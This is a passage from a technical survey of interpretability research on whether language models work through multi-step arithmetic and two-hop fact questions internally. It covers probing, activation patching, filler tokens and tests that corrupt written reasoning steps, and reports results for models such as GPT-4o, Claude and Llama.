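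Activation patching indicated that the model stored each result at the end of its equation and used it in the next. Lin and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. When each position could attend to only the latest six tokens, the length of one equation, the model could no longer solve the problems at all, but accuracy recovered rapidly once the window also included the result of the previous equation.

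This is good evidence of stepwise computation, but the fixed order made the task easier. Each equation used the variable from the equation before it, so the model could keep a running total and ignore the names. An extra equation in the middle, like Eve's sentence in the marble problem, would probably have led it to a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, the team trained a model on equations in shuffled order, which forces a solver to keep track of the names. The table shows the model's accuracy on randomly ordered problems. Random guessing would score about 4%.

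| Steps | No subtracted variables | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The model solved 90% of five-step problems with no subtracted variables but only 26% of three-step problems with two, so the number of steps cannot be its main difficulty. The overall scores, which fell from 83% at three steps to 37% at five, could be misleading on this point because longer problems are also more likely to contain a subtracted variable. Each step after the first had a one-in-four chance of including one, which leaves 56% of three-step problems and 32% of five-step problems without any.

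Pure chaining cannot explain all of these results. A model that always chained would fail nearly every problem with a subtracted variable, but this one solved 73% of the three-step problems that had one. It may have learned to adjust some of the signs. In the example above, subtracting a means subtracting both of the numbers in it, so 10 − 1 − 2 + 4 gives the right answer of 11. A solver that tracked the signs perfectly would get every problem right without computing a or b. Success with subtracted variables would therefore rule out pure chaining but not prove stepwise computation.

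More training data helped considerably. A larger GPT-2, which started from existing weights and saw many more problems, solved 81% of five-step problems with three subtracted variables and 44% of those with four. Lin and colleagues conclude that the flaw remains, but to score 81%, the model must usually have been doing something better than chaining. Problems with four subtracted variables made up only about 0.4% of the five-step problems in training. That cannot fully explain the lower score on them, because they were just as rare in the fixed-order training, which produced a model that handled them well.

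### Direct answers from large models

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with about 70 billion parameters, and told them to reply with only the result. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variables to about 30% on problems with two, whatever the order of the equations. The researchers found the same pattern when they rewrote the equations as sentences about apples.

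| Model and sentence order | No subtracted variables | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in order | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, shuffled | 88% | 39% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in order | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 85% | 64% | 20% |

GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. A solver that occasionally makes a mistake at each step would do much worse on nine steps than on three. The result fits number chaining, but it may also occur because subtracting a stored result is harder than the other operations. Researchers could check this by testing that subtraction alone, with the variable's value given.

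The wrong answers would be better evidence, but only on problems where chaining and stepwise computation give different numbers. In Lin and colleagues' example apple problem, both give 0. A has 4 + 14 apples, C has 12 fewer than A, and S has 6 minus C's number. Working step by step gives 18, 6 and 0, while chaining gives 4 + 14 − 12 − 6 = 0.

### Combining facts from memory

Number chaining doesn't help with a question such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" The question contains no numbers, so the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Other shortcuts are still possible. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could skip the year, 1984, and correctly answer the United States just because it associates that country with an American actress.

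Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to exclude answers reached through shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. They also removed the name from each question and, for each model, discarded the questions it still answered correctly. They scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts separately, and excluded replies that stated the linking fact.

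When the models answered without written steps, their accuracy depended heavily on what connected the two facts. When a country connected them, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o was right 84.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When a year connected them, the scores were 5.7% and 6.7%. Across all the questions, GPT-4o scored 7.6% with direct answers and 92.8% with written steps.

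The overall figure mainly reflects the year questions, which make up 96% of the set. The country scores come from at most 166 questions, but the gap between the two kinds is far too large to be due to chance. The number of layers cannot explain it either, because both kinds take two hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models may see facts about countries together more often in training. Average scores were about three times higher without the team's safeguards, so many apparent successes on less careful tests may come from association.

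Inventing the facts also excludes memorised answers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without written steps, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included direct answers to similar questions about other couples.

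The order of the layers is one possible reason. If a model looks up Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but does not identify Hay as Russ's spouse until layer 20, it has the name too late for the lookup. However, if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but the model still failed.

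Llama 3 8B did better in the other experiments. It gave some correct direct answers when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator directly. It recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined them correctly. It averaged roughly 20%, far above chance.

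Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can definitely combine two facts without writing out the steps. They add that a failure on invented facts may result from the experimental setup rather than a general limit. The marble problem gives all the facts in the prompt, which is one of the easier conditions.

### Newer models and longer chains

Models have become better at answering directly since those studies. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models released up to late 2025 on questions like the one about Tesla. He designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

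| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

At four hops, every model was at or near chance. Independent errors would produce a smaller drop. If Gemini 3 Pro had been equally likely to make an error at every hop, its 34% accuracy at three hops would imply about 24% at four. The drop could mean that the model has too few layers to complete four hops, although four-hop questions may also involve more obscure facts.

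Google does not let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned undetected, which would make its scores too high.

An extra hop can greatly reduce accuracy. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. A model can look up both numbers side by side before adding them. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right, but its accuracy fell to 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but the extra hop is the most likely reason for the drops.

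Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing every fact it might need. When the question and tables were repeated several times, the model correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This confirms that a model can follow a longer chain when the information is in the prompt, as it is in a marble problem, although looking up an entry is simpler than doubling or subtracting.

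In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested models on arithmetic without written steps. The problems were nested expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …), and included multiplication and division, so a running sum of the numbers would rarely give the right answer. The table shows each model's accuracy when the prompt contained the problem once and when it was repeated ten times.

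| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 14% |

Repeating a problem or adding filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, can help a model even though neither adds information. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, the figure in the earlier table. Extra tokens give a model more positions in the text at which to compute, although each position still passes through the same number of layers.

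Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found large gains with filler on a task much closer to the marble problem. The model reads a list of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and has to give the value of 3da − 79. Here da is 81, so the answer is 164. With filler, direct accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3, from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, and from 31% to 46% for the newer Kimi K2.5.

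On their other tasks, Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question did not help. Models therefore seem to benefit from space to work on a question they have already read, not simply from a longer prompt. Inside DeepSeek-V3, intermediate values from earlier in the chain appeared in earlier layers, with or without filler. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before it wrote that value. Filler therefore spreads out a single pass without storing results for later passes the way written steps do.

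These results suggest that direct answers don't always come from shortcuts. Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024, so current models may no longer fail on two subtracted variables. Researchers need to measure how many hops each model can complete without written steps on each kind of problem.

### Whether the written steps do the work

Higher accuracy with written steps does not prove that a model uses those steps to reach its answer. It could find the answer by other means and write steps that fit it. One way to check is to corrupt a step and see how this affects the answer. For example, a researcher could start the solution to the marble problem with "Ben has 4 + 3 = 8" and let the model continue.

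| How the model continues | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cal has 16, so Dee has 11" | 11 | It used the written 8 |
| "Ben has 7, not 8, so Cal has 14" | 9 | It checked the step and corrected it |
| "Cal has 14, so Dee has 9" | 9 | It worked out Ben's marbles again without mentioning the error |
| "Dee has 9" | 9 | It found the answer without using the written step |

An answer of 11 is strong evidence that the written value affects the model's answer, because a model that ignored the text would be unlikely to give that number. The right answer is more ambiguous, since the model could reach it by checking the steps carefully or by ignoring them.

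Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran tests of this kind on 13 models, using 100 GSM8K problems for each of five types of change. The models received the beginning of a solution, either correct or altered, and had to complete it. The changes were:

- a wrong result in one equation;
- a switch of units, such as giving 240 minutes as 14,400 seconds;
- a false claim that the problem's author believes a wrong equation, placed after the correct one;
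- missing steps, followed by a prompt for the answer;
- unnecessary remarks between correct steps.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the rise, also in points, in the share of right answers that stayed right after the change, for each tenfold increase in model size.

| Change | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | Gain per tenfold size |
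|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | −18.0 | −58 | −25 | −7 | 19.4 |
| Different units | −8.6 | −33 | −20 | −8 | 6.5 |
| False claim | −2.8 | −7 | +2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Extra remarks | −0.4 | −6 | −4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Wrong results lowered scores the most, mainly in small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, and Google's Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained a point, which could easily be chance. The relation to size is approximate because the study relied on outside estimates for several models whose developers don't disclose their size.

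In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend, and then gives away half of the total. The correct total is 56, but the altered solution gave it as 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered solution contained the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated the amount as 33 and got the right answer. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes and also recalculated the amount, but it did not point out the error.

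Aravindan and Kejriwal treat GPT-4o mini's response as a failure to recognise errors. It is also good evidence of stepwise computation, because the model took an intermediate quantity from the text and used it correctly in the next step. A person given a half-finished solution might well do the same. The small models' large losses therefore suggest that they use their written steps to reach an answer, even though they don't check them.

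The high scores of the large models are harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the new calculation in its reply to the 89, which shows that it made a correction. But GSM8K problems are short, and a strong model may be able to solve many of them without writing anything. We can't tell from an unchanged score how often a model made a correction and how often it solved the problem without the written steps.

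The other four changes are weaker evidence of whether models use their steps. Switching units leaves the solution valid, and some questions never specified a unit, so an answer marked wrong could be a correct one given in seconds. When steps were missing, a model could write them itself, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so this change did not test direct answers. In the printed example of extra remarks, the altered text still contains the complete solution and the answer, which a model could copy.

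The false claims had a less predictable effect. In one problem, someone does 30 squats one day and adds five each day, reaching 45 three days later. When given the statement that the author believed 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B made the daily increase itself grow by five and answered 60, without using the false equation. Both this mistake and copying the false equation would be scored as wrong, so researchers have to read the continuation to tell which occurred.

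Stopping the model right after the altered step gives it less opportunity to correct the error. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a method that makes small random changes to the numbers in one step, then immediately prompts the model for the final result. It also repeats the test with all the earlier steps altered. Otherwise, a model might recover the right value from an earlier line, which would make the altered step seem unimportant. In the marble problem, an immediate answer of 11 would again show that the model had used the 8.

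*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that replacing intermediate results in the written steps of two tasks often changed the later steps and the final answer as expected. The written numbers behaved like program variables, whose values later instructions use.

A model might still work out a value silently before writing it down. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this on short chains of equations. In a small check of 40 pairs of problems, replacing the model's internal state before it began to write never changed the intermediate value it wrote, which suggests that it computed the value while writing. When a model answers directly, it can hold the right intermediate value without using it. A probe could read this value 74% of the time just before the answer, but replacing only the part of the internal state that carried it changed the answer in no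 more than 3% of pairs.

Corrupting a model's written steps is most informative on chains that the model can solve with written steps but not without them, so researchers should first measure accuracy without written steps at each chain length. If a model nearly always fails a ten-hop problem without written steps but solves it with them, it probably did not have the answer before it began writing. Changing one intermediate number in its solution then tests whether the later steps depend on that number, with much less risk that the model falls back on a direct answer.

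## What can be read inside the model

A correct answer and a tidy written solution don't show how a model reached its number. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on iGSM problems, pairing each problem and its correct answer with a written solution from an unrelated problem. The model learned to write solutions about the wrong quantities, and none of them passed the automatic check. It still answered 82% of problems correctly at the lengths it was trained on. It correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering 0 would score about 15%.

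The model's text does not show how it solved the short problems. It could have computed each step silently or used a shortcut, and its scores are consistent with both. Researchers therefore examine a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the text. Probing tests what information the activations contain, and activation patching tests whether the model uses it.

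### How a probe works

To test whether a model works out Cal's 14 marbles before it answers, a researcher can generate thousands of marble problems with different numbers and run the model on each. The researcher saves the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word of the question, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict Cal's number from those activations alone. If the probe does far better than guessing on problems left out of its training, the activations contain information about Cal's number.

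A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't computed the number being probed for. If Dee always has 5 fewer marbles than Cal, a probe for Cal's number could succeed by reading Dee's, so that difference must also vary across problems. A powerful probe could also find the 4, the 3 and the 2 in the activations and do the arithmetic itself. Researchers limit this risk by using very simple classifiers and by running the same probe on an untrained network. A failed probe doesn't show that the number is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

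The most important limit of a probe is that it shows only that information is present. A model could represent Cal's 14 and still get Dee's number without using it. Garcia's model, for example, had an almost perfect internal count of cats, but that count rarely reached its answer.

### How activation patching works

Patching needs a second problem, the donor. In this one, Ann again has 4 marbles, but Ben has 5 more than Ann, Cal has three times as many as Ben, and Dee has 2 fewer than Cal. Ben therefore has 9, Cal 27 and Dee 25. The test has four steps:

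1. Run the model on the donor problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original problem and record its answer, 9.
3. Run it on the original problem again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with those from the donor.
4. Compare the new answer with what each possible content would produce.

| What the copied activations carry | Answer to the original problem |
|---|---|
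| Nothing that the model uses | 9 |
| Ben's 9 | 9 × 2 − 5 = 13 |
| Cal's 27 | 27 − 5 = 22 |
| Dee's 25 | 25 |

An answer of 22 would be strong evidence that the model stores Cal's number there and uses it for the last hop.

Patching often moves the model's scores only partway towards the donor's answer, so researchers measure the size of the shift. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtract the model's internal score for the original answer from its score for the donor's answer. If this margin is −4 in the original run, +4 in the donor run and +2 after patching, it has moved 6 of the 8 points between the two runs. The effect is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

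Patching has limits too. The copied activations usually carry several facts at once, and they may put the model in a state that no real problem would produce. If patching doesn't change the answer, another part of the model may hold a copy of the information.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used both methods on short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B began to write its solution, a probe could identify which of ten possible digits was B's value 50.5% of the time, and A's 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing, both figures rose to almost 100%. Eight other open models gave similar results.

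A probe could partly read the value of B from the activations for the problem text, but Qwen barely used this information. When the researchers overwrote the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in the problem, the value that Qwen later wrote for B hardly ever changed. It did change when they overwrote the activations for the same equation in the written solution. In some other models, overwriting the activations for the problem text had a weak effect. These results support the view that the models calculate as they write.

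In another set of problems, Kudo and colleagues added an equation for C that the answer did not need. Before the model began writing, C's value was almost as readable as B's (43.7% against 47.7%). During the written steps, B's readability rose to 100%, while C's never passed 24%. The model therefore did not fully work out C, but a clear difference between B and C appeared only when it started writing.

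### Planning in models trained on iGSM

The best-known probing study of chained problems, *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer models from scratch on iGSM's medium or hard problems, which had up to 15 and 21 operations respectively. With the question at the end, the medium model solved 99.3% of new problems at 15 operations, and the hard model solved 99.5% at 21. On problems longer than those in training, the medium model solved 92.0% at 20 operations and 77.9% at 23, and the hard model solved 84.3% at 32.

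No memorised solution could have the right length for these longer problems, so the models had learned something more general. But they were also less reliable at each operation when problems were longer. If the first model had kept the success rate per operation that it had on problems with 15 operations, it would have solved 98.9% of problems with 23 operations. A model that Puduppully's team trained with the same recipe solved only 58.0% of problems of that length.

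On ordinary test problems, the original models almost never computed a quantity that the answer did not need. The average number of such quantities in a correct solution rounded to 0.00. When the researchers kept the story but asked about a different quantity, the average rose to as much as 0.44. They concluded that the models plan which quantities to compute before they write.

Puduppully and colleagues object that the training solutions contained no unneeded steps either. When they trained models on valid solutions with extra steps, the models wrote extra steps too. The brevity therefore comes partly from the training solutions. But a model still needs some way to identify which quantities to leave out when it solves a new problem.

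The probes in *Physics of Language Models* looked for such a way. An ordinary probe answers one fixed question, but here the question concerned any quantity in the problem, such as whether the answer needs the number of walruses in an estuary. The researchers cut the text off at the point of interest, added the name of the quantity, and trained a simple classifier on the last layer. They left the model itself unchanged, apart from a small adjustment to how it reads its input. They asked six things:

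- whether the answer needs the quantity;
- whether one quantity depends on another;
- whether the solution has already computed the quantity;
- what its value is;
- whether the solution could compute it next;
- whether it is both needed and ready to compute next.

By the end of the question, before the model wrote its first step, the probe correctly told needed from unneeded quantities 99.8% of the time in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in those with 23. The longest problems have so few unneeded quantities that always guessing "needed" would also score well, which makes the second figure less impressive. The re-asked questions are a better test because they usually leave more quantities unneeded. On these, the probe was right 93% to 96% of the time in the medium set and 90% to 92% in the hard set.

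The other probes could also score well by guessing. Always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time on whether one quantity depends on another, and 92% of the time on whether a quantity is needed and ready. The researchers therefore reported accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" cases, and it was mostly above 90% for both.

The probes could also read dependencies between quantities that had nothing to do with the question. The researchers call the model's encoding of these dependencies a skill beyond what the training data requires. It may still help with the task when the story comes first, because the model processes the story before the question shows which dependencies matter. But models given the question first encoded the unneeded dependencies almost as clearly, and this explanation is weaker for them.

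### Predicting mistakes

The probes also predicted some of the model's errors. On re-asked questions in the hard set, they misclassified about 8% to 10% of all quantities. But of the unneeded quantities that the model later computed, the probes had classed 76% to 83% as needed before the model wrote its first step.

The probe for whether a quantity was needed and ready to compute was right more than 98% of the time overall. It was right only 41% to 52% of the time on the first quantity in a wrong solution that the model should not have computed yet or at all. About half of these mistakes therefore matched an error already readable inside the model and were not just unlucky word choices.

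However, the probes would produce many false alarms if used as a warning system. In a problem with 30 quantities, an error rate of 8% means two or three wrong readings, yet the models computed fewer than one unneeded quantity per correct solution, so most wrong readings evidently had no effect on the text. Kudo and colleagues also point out that the iGSM study did not test causation. It shows that a plan is readable before writing begins and that errors in the plan tend to accompany errors in the solution, but it does not show that the model follows the plan.

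These models were trained only on iGSM problems, so they might have little in common with ordinary language models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) offers some evidence against this. It substituted iGSM problems for 0.09% of the training text of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The model was less accurate than the specialised ones, but it too solved problems longer than any in its iGSM training and could write solutions with no unnecessary steps.

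### Why depth matters more than width

A model can be deep, with many layers, or wide, with many numbers at each position. The table shows how models of different shapes did on hard iGSM problems with the question at the end. The four-layer model has about twice as many parameters as each of the others.

| Layers | Width | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 72% | 46% | 27% |
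| 8 | 960 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 12 | 768 | 99.5% | 96% | 84% |
| 16 | 640 | 99.6% | 97% | 89% |
| 20 | 576 | 99.8% | 97% | 87% |

*Physics of Language Models* concludes that depth is crucial for this kind of problem. Most of the improvement came from increasing the depth from four layers to eight, and the 20-layer model did no better than the 16-layer one.

Depth matters even when a model writes out every step. Each written result leaves less for the layers to compute, but the model still has to choose which quantity to write first, and the training solutions never spell out that choice. In the marble problem, a solver has to trace Dee back to Cal, Ben and Ann before it can begin with Ann.

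Probes at different layers support this explanation. In early layers, they could identify needed quantities close to the question, such as Cal, but quantities further back became readable only in later layers, as if the model were tracing the chain backwards. The four-layer model also scored much higher when the question came before the story (53% instead of 27% at 32 operations), possibly because it could start selecting quantities while processing the story.

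The researchers add that the model would need less depth if it wrote out the backward search. A single layer may handle several hops less accurately, so they do not claim that each hop takes one layer.

### Why shuffled sentences did less harm here

iGSM problems list their sentences in random order, and the models still coped with longer chains. The small model that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled equations fell back on chaining numbers. The main difference is probably that it had to answer directly. It had to match names to values, find the right order and do all the arithmetic in one pass through its layers.

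An iGSM model also has to find the right order, but it writes one operation at a time. Once the text contains "Ben has 7", the model can look up Ben's number there, and the position of the original sentence no longer matters. Training also rewards the correct value at every step, whereas training on direct answers rewards only the correct final number, so a model can learn any rule that often produces it.

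The two studies also differ in their training data. The iGSM generator can produce practically endless problems, while Lin's team used 25,000 patterns for each length from two to five steps and found that more data helped their model. A cleaner test would train two identical models on the same shuffled equations, one with written steps and one without.

### Choosing an operation before calculating

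Cheng and colleagues asked whether models that answer directly fail at setting up a problem or at the arithmetic. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked the models for the final amount, the expression 12 × (50/60), and the value of that expression. They also replaced the numbers with letters, so the correct answer was x × (y/60).

On GSM8K problems, models were better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Writing out the steps raised accuracy on the original problems by an average of 62.8 percentage points across four models, and on the bare calculations by 58.7 points. It raised accuracy in writing expressions with numbers by 17.6 points, and expressions with letters by 6.7 points.

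Arithmetic was therefore a serious obstacle to direct answers, but not the only one, because Llama 3 8B gave the right expression with letters only 45.7% of the time when it wrote no steps. The comparison also favours expressions. A model writes an expression piece by piece, which is a little like writing steps, but it has to produce a number almost at once.

The researchers generated 3,600 problems with one or two operations, many of them in pairs. For example, someone with 5 apples might buy 3 more in one version and eat 3 in the other. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the choice between addition and subtraction appeared at the last word of the prompt around layers 13 and 14. Information about the numbers reached that position at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18.

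Patching confirmed that the model represents the operation in earlier layers than the answer. The test copied activations from a donor problem, 5 + 3 = 8, into the model's run on the original problem, 11 − 7 = 4. Copying from layers 13 and 14 raised the model's support for 18, the sum of 11 and 7, so the copy had transferred the addition but not the donor's numbers. Copying from layer 18 produced 8, the donor's answer.

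Copying activations also worked when the donor problem used letters instead of numbers. Activations from a problem whose answer was x − y, copied into a problem that required 5 + 3, could change the model's answer from 8 to 2, even when the two problems told different stories. Memorised answers don't easily explain this, because the donor problem contained no numbers.

The keyword rule could still explain much of this pattern, because a solver that turns "buys" into plus and "eats" into minus also chooses an operation before calculating. Patching shows that the model uses the chosen operation, but not how the model chose it. The results for Llama 3 8B cover only problems with a single operation. Llama solved just 16.5% of two-operation problems, so the researchers studied those only in two Qwen models.

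### Four stages in Llama 3.3 70B

Qu and Gomes extended this work to real school problems and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They divide the model's processing into four stages. The last column shows how the stages apply to the marble problem.

| Stage | Complete by layer | Change in the activations | Marble problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Names from the story fade and operations become readable | Four linked quantities, with no Ann and no marbles |
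| Operation planning | 36 | The sequence of operations takes shape | (a + b) × c − d |
| Operand binding | 40 | The problem's numbers arrive | (4 + 3) × 2 − 5 |
| Computation | 80 | The answer becomes readable | 9 |

The researchers found the boundaries by comparing activations just before the answer across many problems. At layers 22 and 36, activations for problems with different structures became less similar, while activations for problems that differed only in names and numbers stayed as similar as before. At layer 40, activations for the second group also began to diverge, as expected once they include each problem's numbers.

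The accuracy of probes at detecting names and other story words fell from 78% to 53% at layer 22, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy for the problem's numbers rose from guessing level to 77% at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer reached 93% by layer 80. The probes used problems that the model had answered correctly without written steps, about a quarter of the total, so the results may apply mainly to easier problems.

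No probe could identify the plan itself, because many formulas are equivalent and the model may use any of them. Qu and Gomes instead used patching on pairs of problems, one of which had an extra clause that required another operation. They padded the shorter problem to the same length, then replaced the longer problem's activations with the shorter one's across the whole text. Up to layer 22, this completely removed the model's support for the longer problem's answer. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 0.21, because the model had already extracted most of the information it needed from the text.

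When the two problems had the same operations but different numbers, the effect of copying was still 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore took the operations from the text before it took the numbers.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a worked solution that was complete for the shorter problem but lacked the last step of the longer one. In the longer problem, they then replaced only the activations at the solution's final word with those from the shorter problem. Doing this at layer 30 hardly changed the model's tendency to announce an answer (0.08), but doing it at layer 36 raised that tendency almost to its level on the shorter problem (0.88).

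### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

Qu and Gomes built their own version of GSM-NoOp. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three irrelevant clauses for each problem template, and a person chose one that was tempting to use but left the answer unchanged. A program then filled in the names and numbers. The researchers made one control set of neutral filler with the same numbers and another whose filler had no digits. Each set has 5,000 questions.

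| Added to the problem | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 24.1% |
| Filler without digits | 94.1% | 23.7% |
| Filler with the same numbers | 89.8% | 17.4% |
| Tempting irrelevant clause | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| Clause that requires another operation | 91.2% | 6.8% |

When the model wrote out its steps, the extra length of an irrelevant clause lowered the score by about one point, the unneeded number by another four, and the clause's tempting meaning by a further twelve. An irrelevant clause also did far more harm than one that required an extra operation. When the model answered directly, the extra operation did more harm, probably because the model had to fit it into the same number of layers.

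The more tempting a clause is, the more likely a sensible reader would also use it. The researchers checked only a random sample of the finished questions by hand, so ambiguous questions may account for part of the twelve points.

To locate the failure, one experiment used 346 pairs of problems in which the model solved the filler version and failed the version with the tempting clause. Copying activations from the filler problem over the text of the failed problem fully restored support for the right answer up to layer 22, but only a tenth of it by layer 36. Mistakes about numbers should remain repairable until about layer 39, so the earlier decline suggests that the failure lies in the choice of operations.

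They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions in the text. For each head in layers 23 to 36, they calculated whether the information it brought in from the irrelevant clause pushed the model towards or away from starting a sentence that used the clause. They found 163 heads that pushed towards it and 134 that pushed away.

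The table shows the results of switching these heads off on ordinary problems the model had solved, and of doubling their output on distractor problems it had failed.

| Heads | Solved problems still right with heads off | Failed problems now right with heads doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that push against the clause | 47% | 51% |
| 163 that push towards it | 6% | 33% |
| All 297 | 2% | 45% |
| Random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

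Doubling the 134 heads repaired 51% of the failures. Doubling random heads repaired 19%, so some failures were close enough to correct that almost any disturbance could fix them. Accuracy on the distractor set would rise from 78% to about 89% if doubling the 134 heads did no harm on problems the model already solved, but the researchers report no test of this.

The heads do not divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones. Doubling the heads that push towards the clause also fixed a third of the failures, and switching them off made the model fail nearly all the ordinary problems. Qu and Gomes explain that their measure captures only a head's direct response to the clause, while doubling changes everything the head does.

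With all 297 heads switched off, the model solved only 2% of the problems it had solved before. Damage to many other functions could be just as harmful, so this result alone would not show that the heads plan operations. Two people therefore classified 60 of the resulting failures without knowing which heads were off. In 91% of them, the model had read the problem correctly but used the wrong operations or left some out, compared with 10% when random heads were switched off.

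In one problem, fog needs 398 minutes to spread over each 3-mile stretch of a 42-mile-long city, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. With randomly chosen heads turned off, the model used the right operations and output 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied by 42, and output 398.

This is good evidence that layers 23 to 36 are important for choosing operations. It is weaker evidence that the 297 selected heads are important, because all the random heads came from outside those layers. Switching off random heads in the same layers would show whether the selected heads matter more than the others there.

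### An orderly procedure that still fails

Cheng's team found an orderly sequence of operations and calculations, while Mirzadeh's team found that irrelevant clauses hurt performance and took this as a sign of pattern matching. Qu and Gomes argue that both observations can be true of the same model. If the model wrongly includes Eve's 6 extra marbles in its plan, it may form (4 + 3 + 6) × 2 − 5, insert the numbers and calculate correctly, and answer 21.

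A solver that uses every number in order would also answer 21, but it would fail on almost every problem with a tempting clause. Llama 3.3 70B solved 78% of these problems. Its plans seem to be unreliable when there are distractors, which is more like a careful reader who sometimes makes mistakes than a solver that always uses every number. The results do not rule out a shortcut in planning, such as a keyword that sometimes triggers an unnecessary subtraction.

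The four stages also appeared in two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but the repair was much weaker. Doubling the better set of heads fixed 37% of Gemma's failures and 26% of Qwen's, while doubling random heads fixed 22% and 21%. Qwen's difference is well within the margin of error. Switching off heads did the most damage in Gemma when those heads push towards the clause, and in Qwen when they push against it, so the two sets do not play the same roles in every model.

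Probes also detected the stages at the same layers of Llama on SVAMP problems, and a partly similar sequence on questions about fictional family trees. But the researchers did not repeat the patching or the tests on heads outside GSM-style problems. All these methods require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have for open models but not for most of the leading commercial ones.

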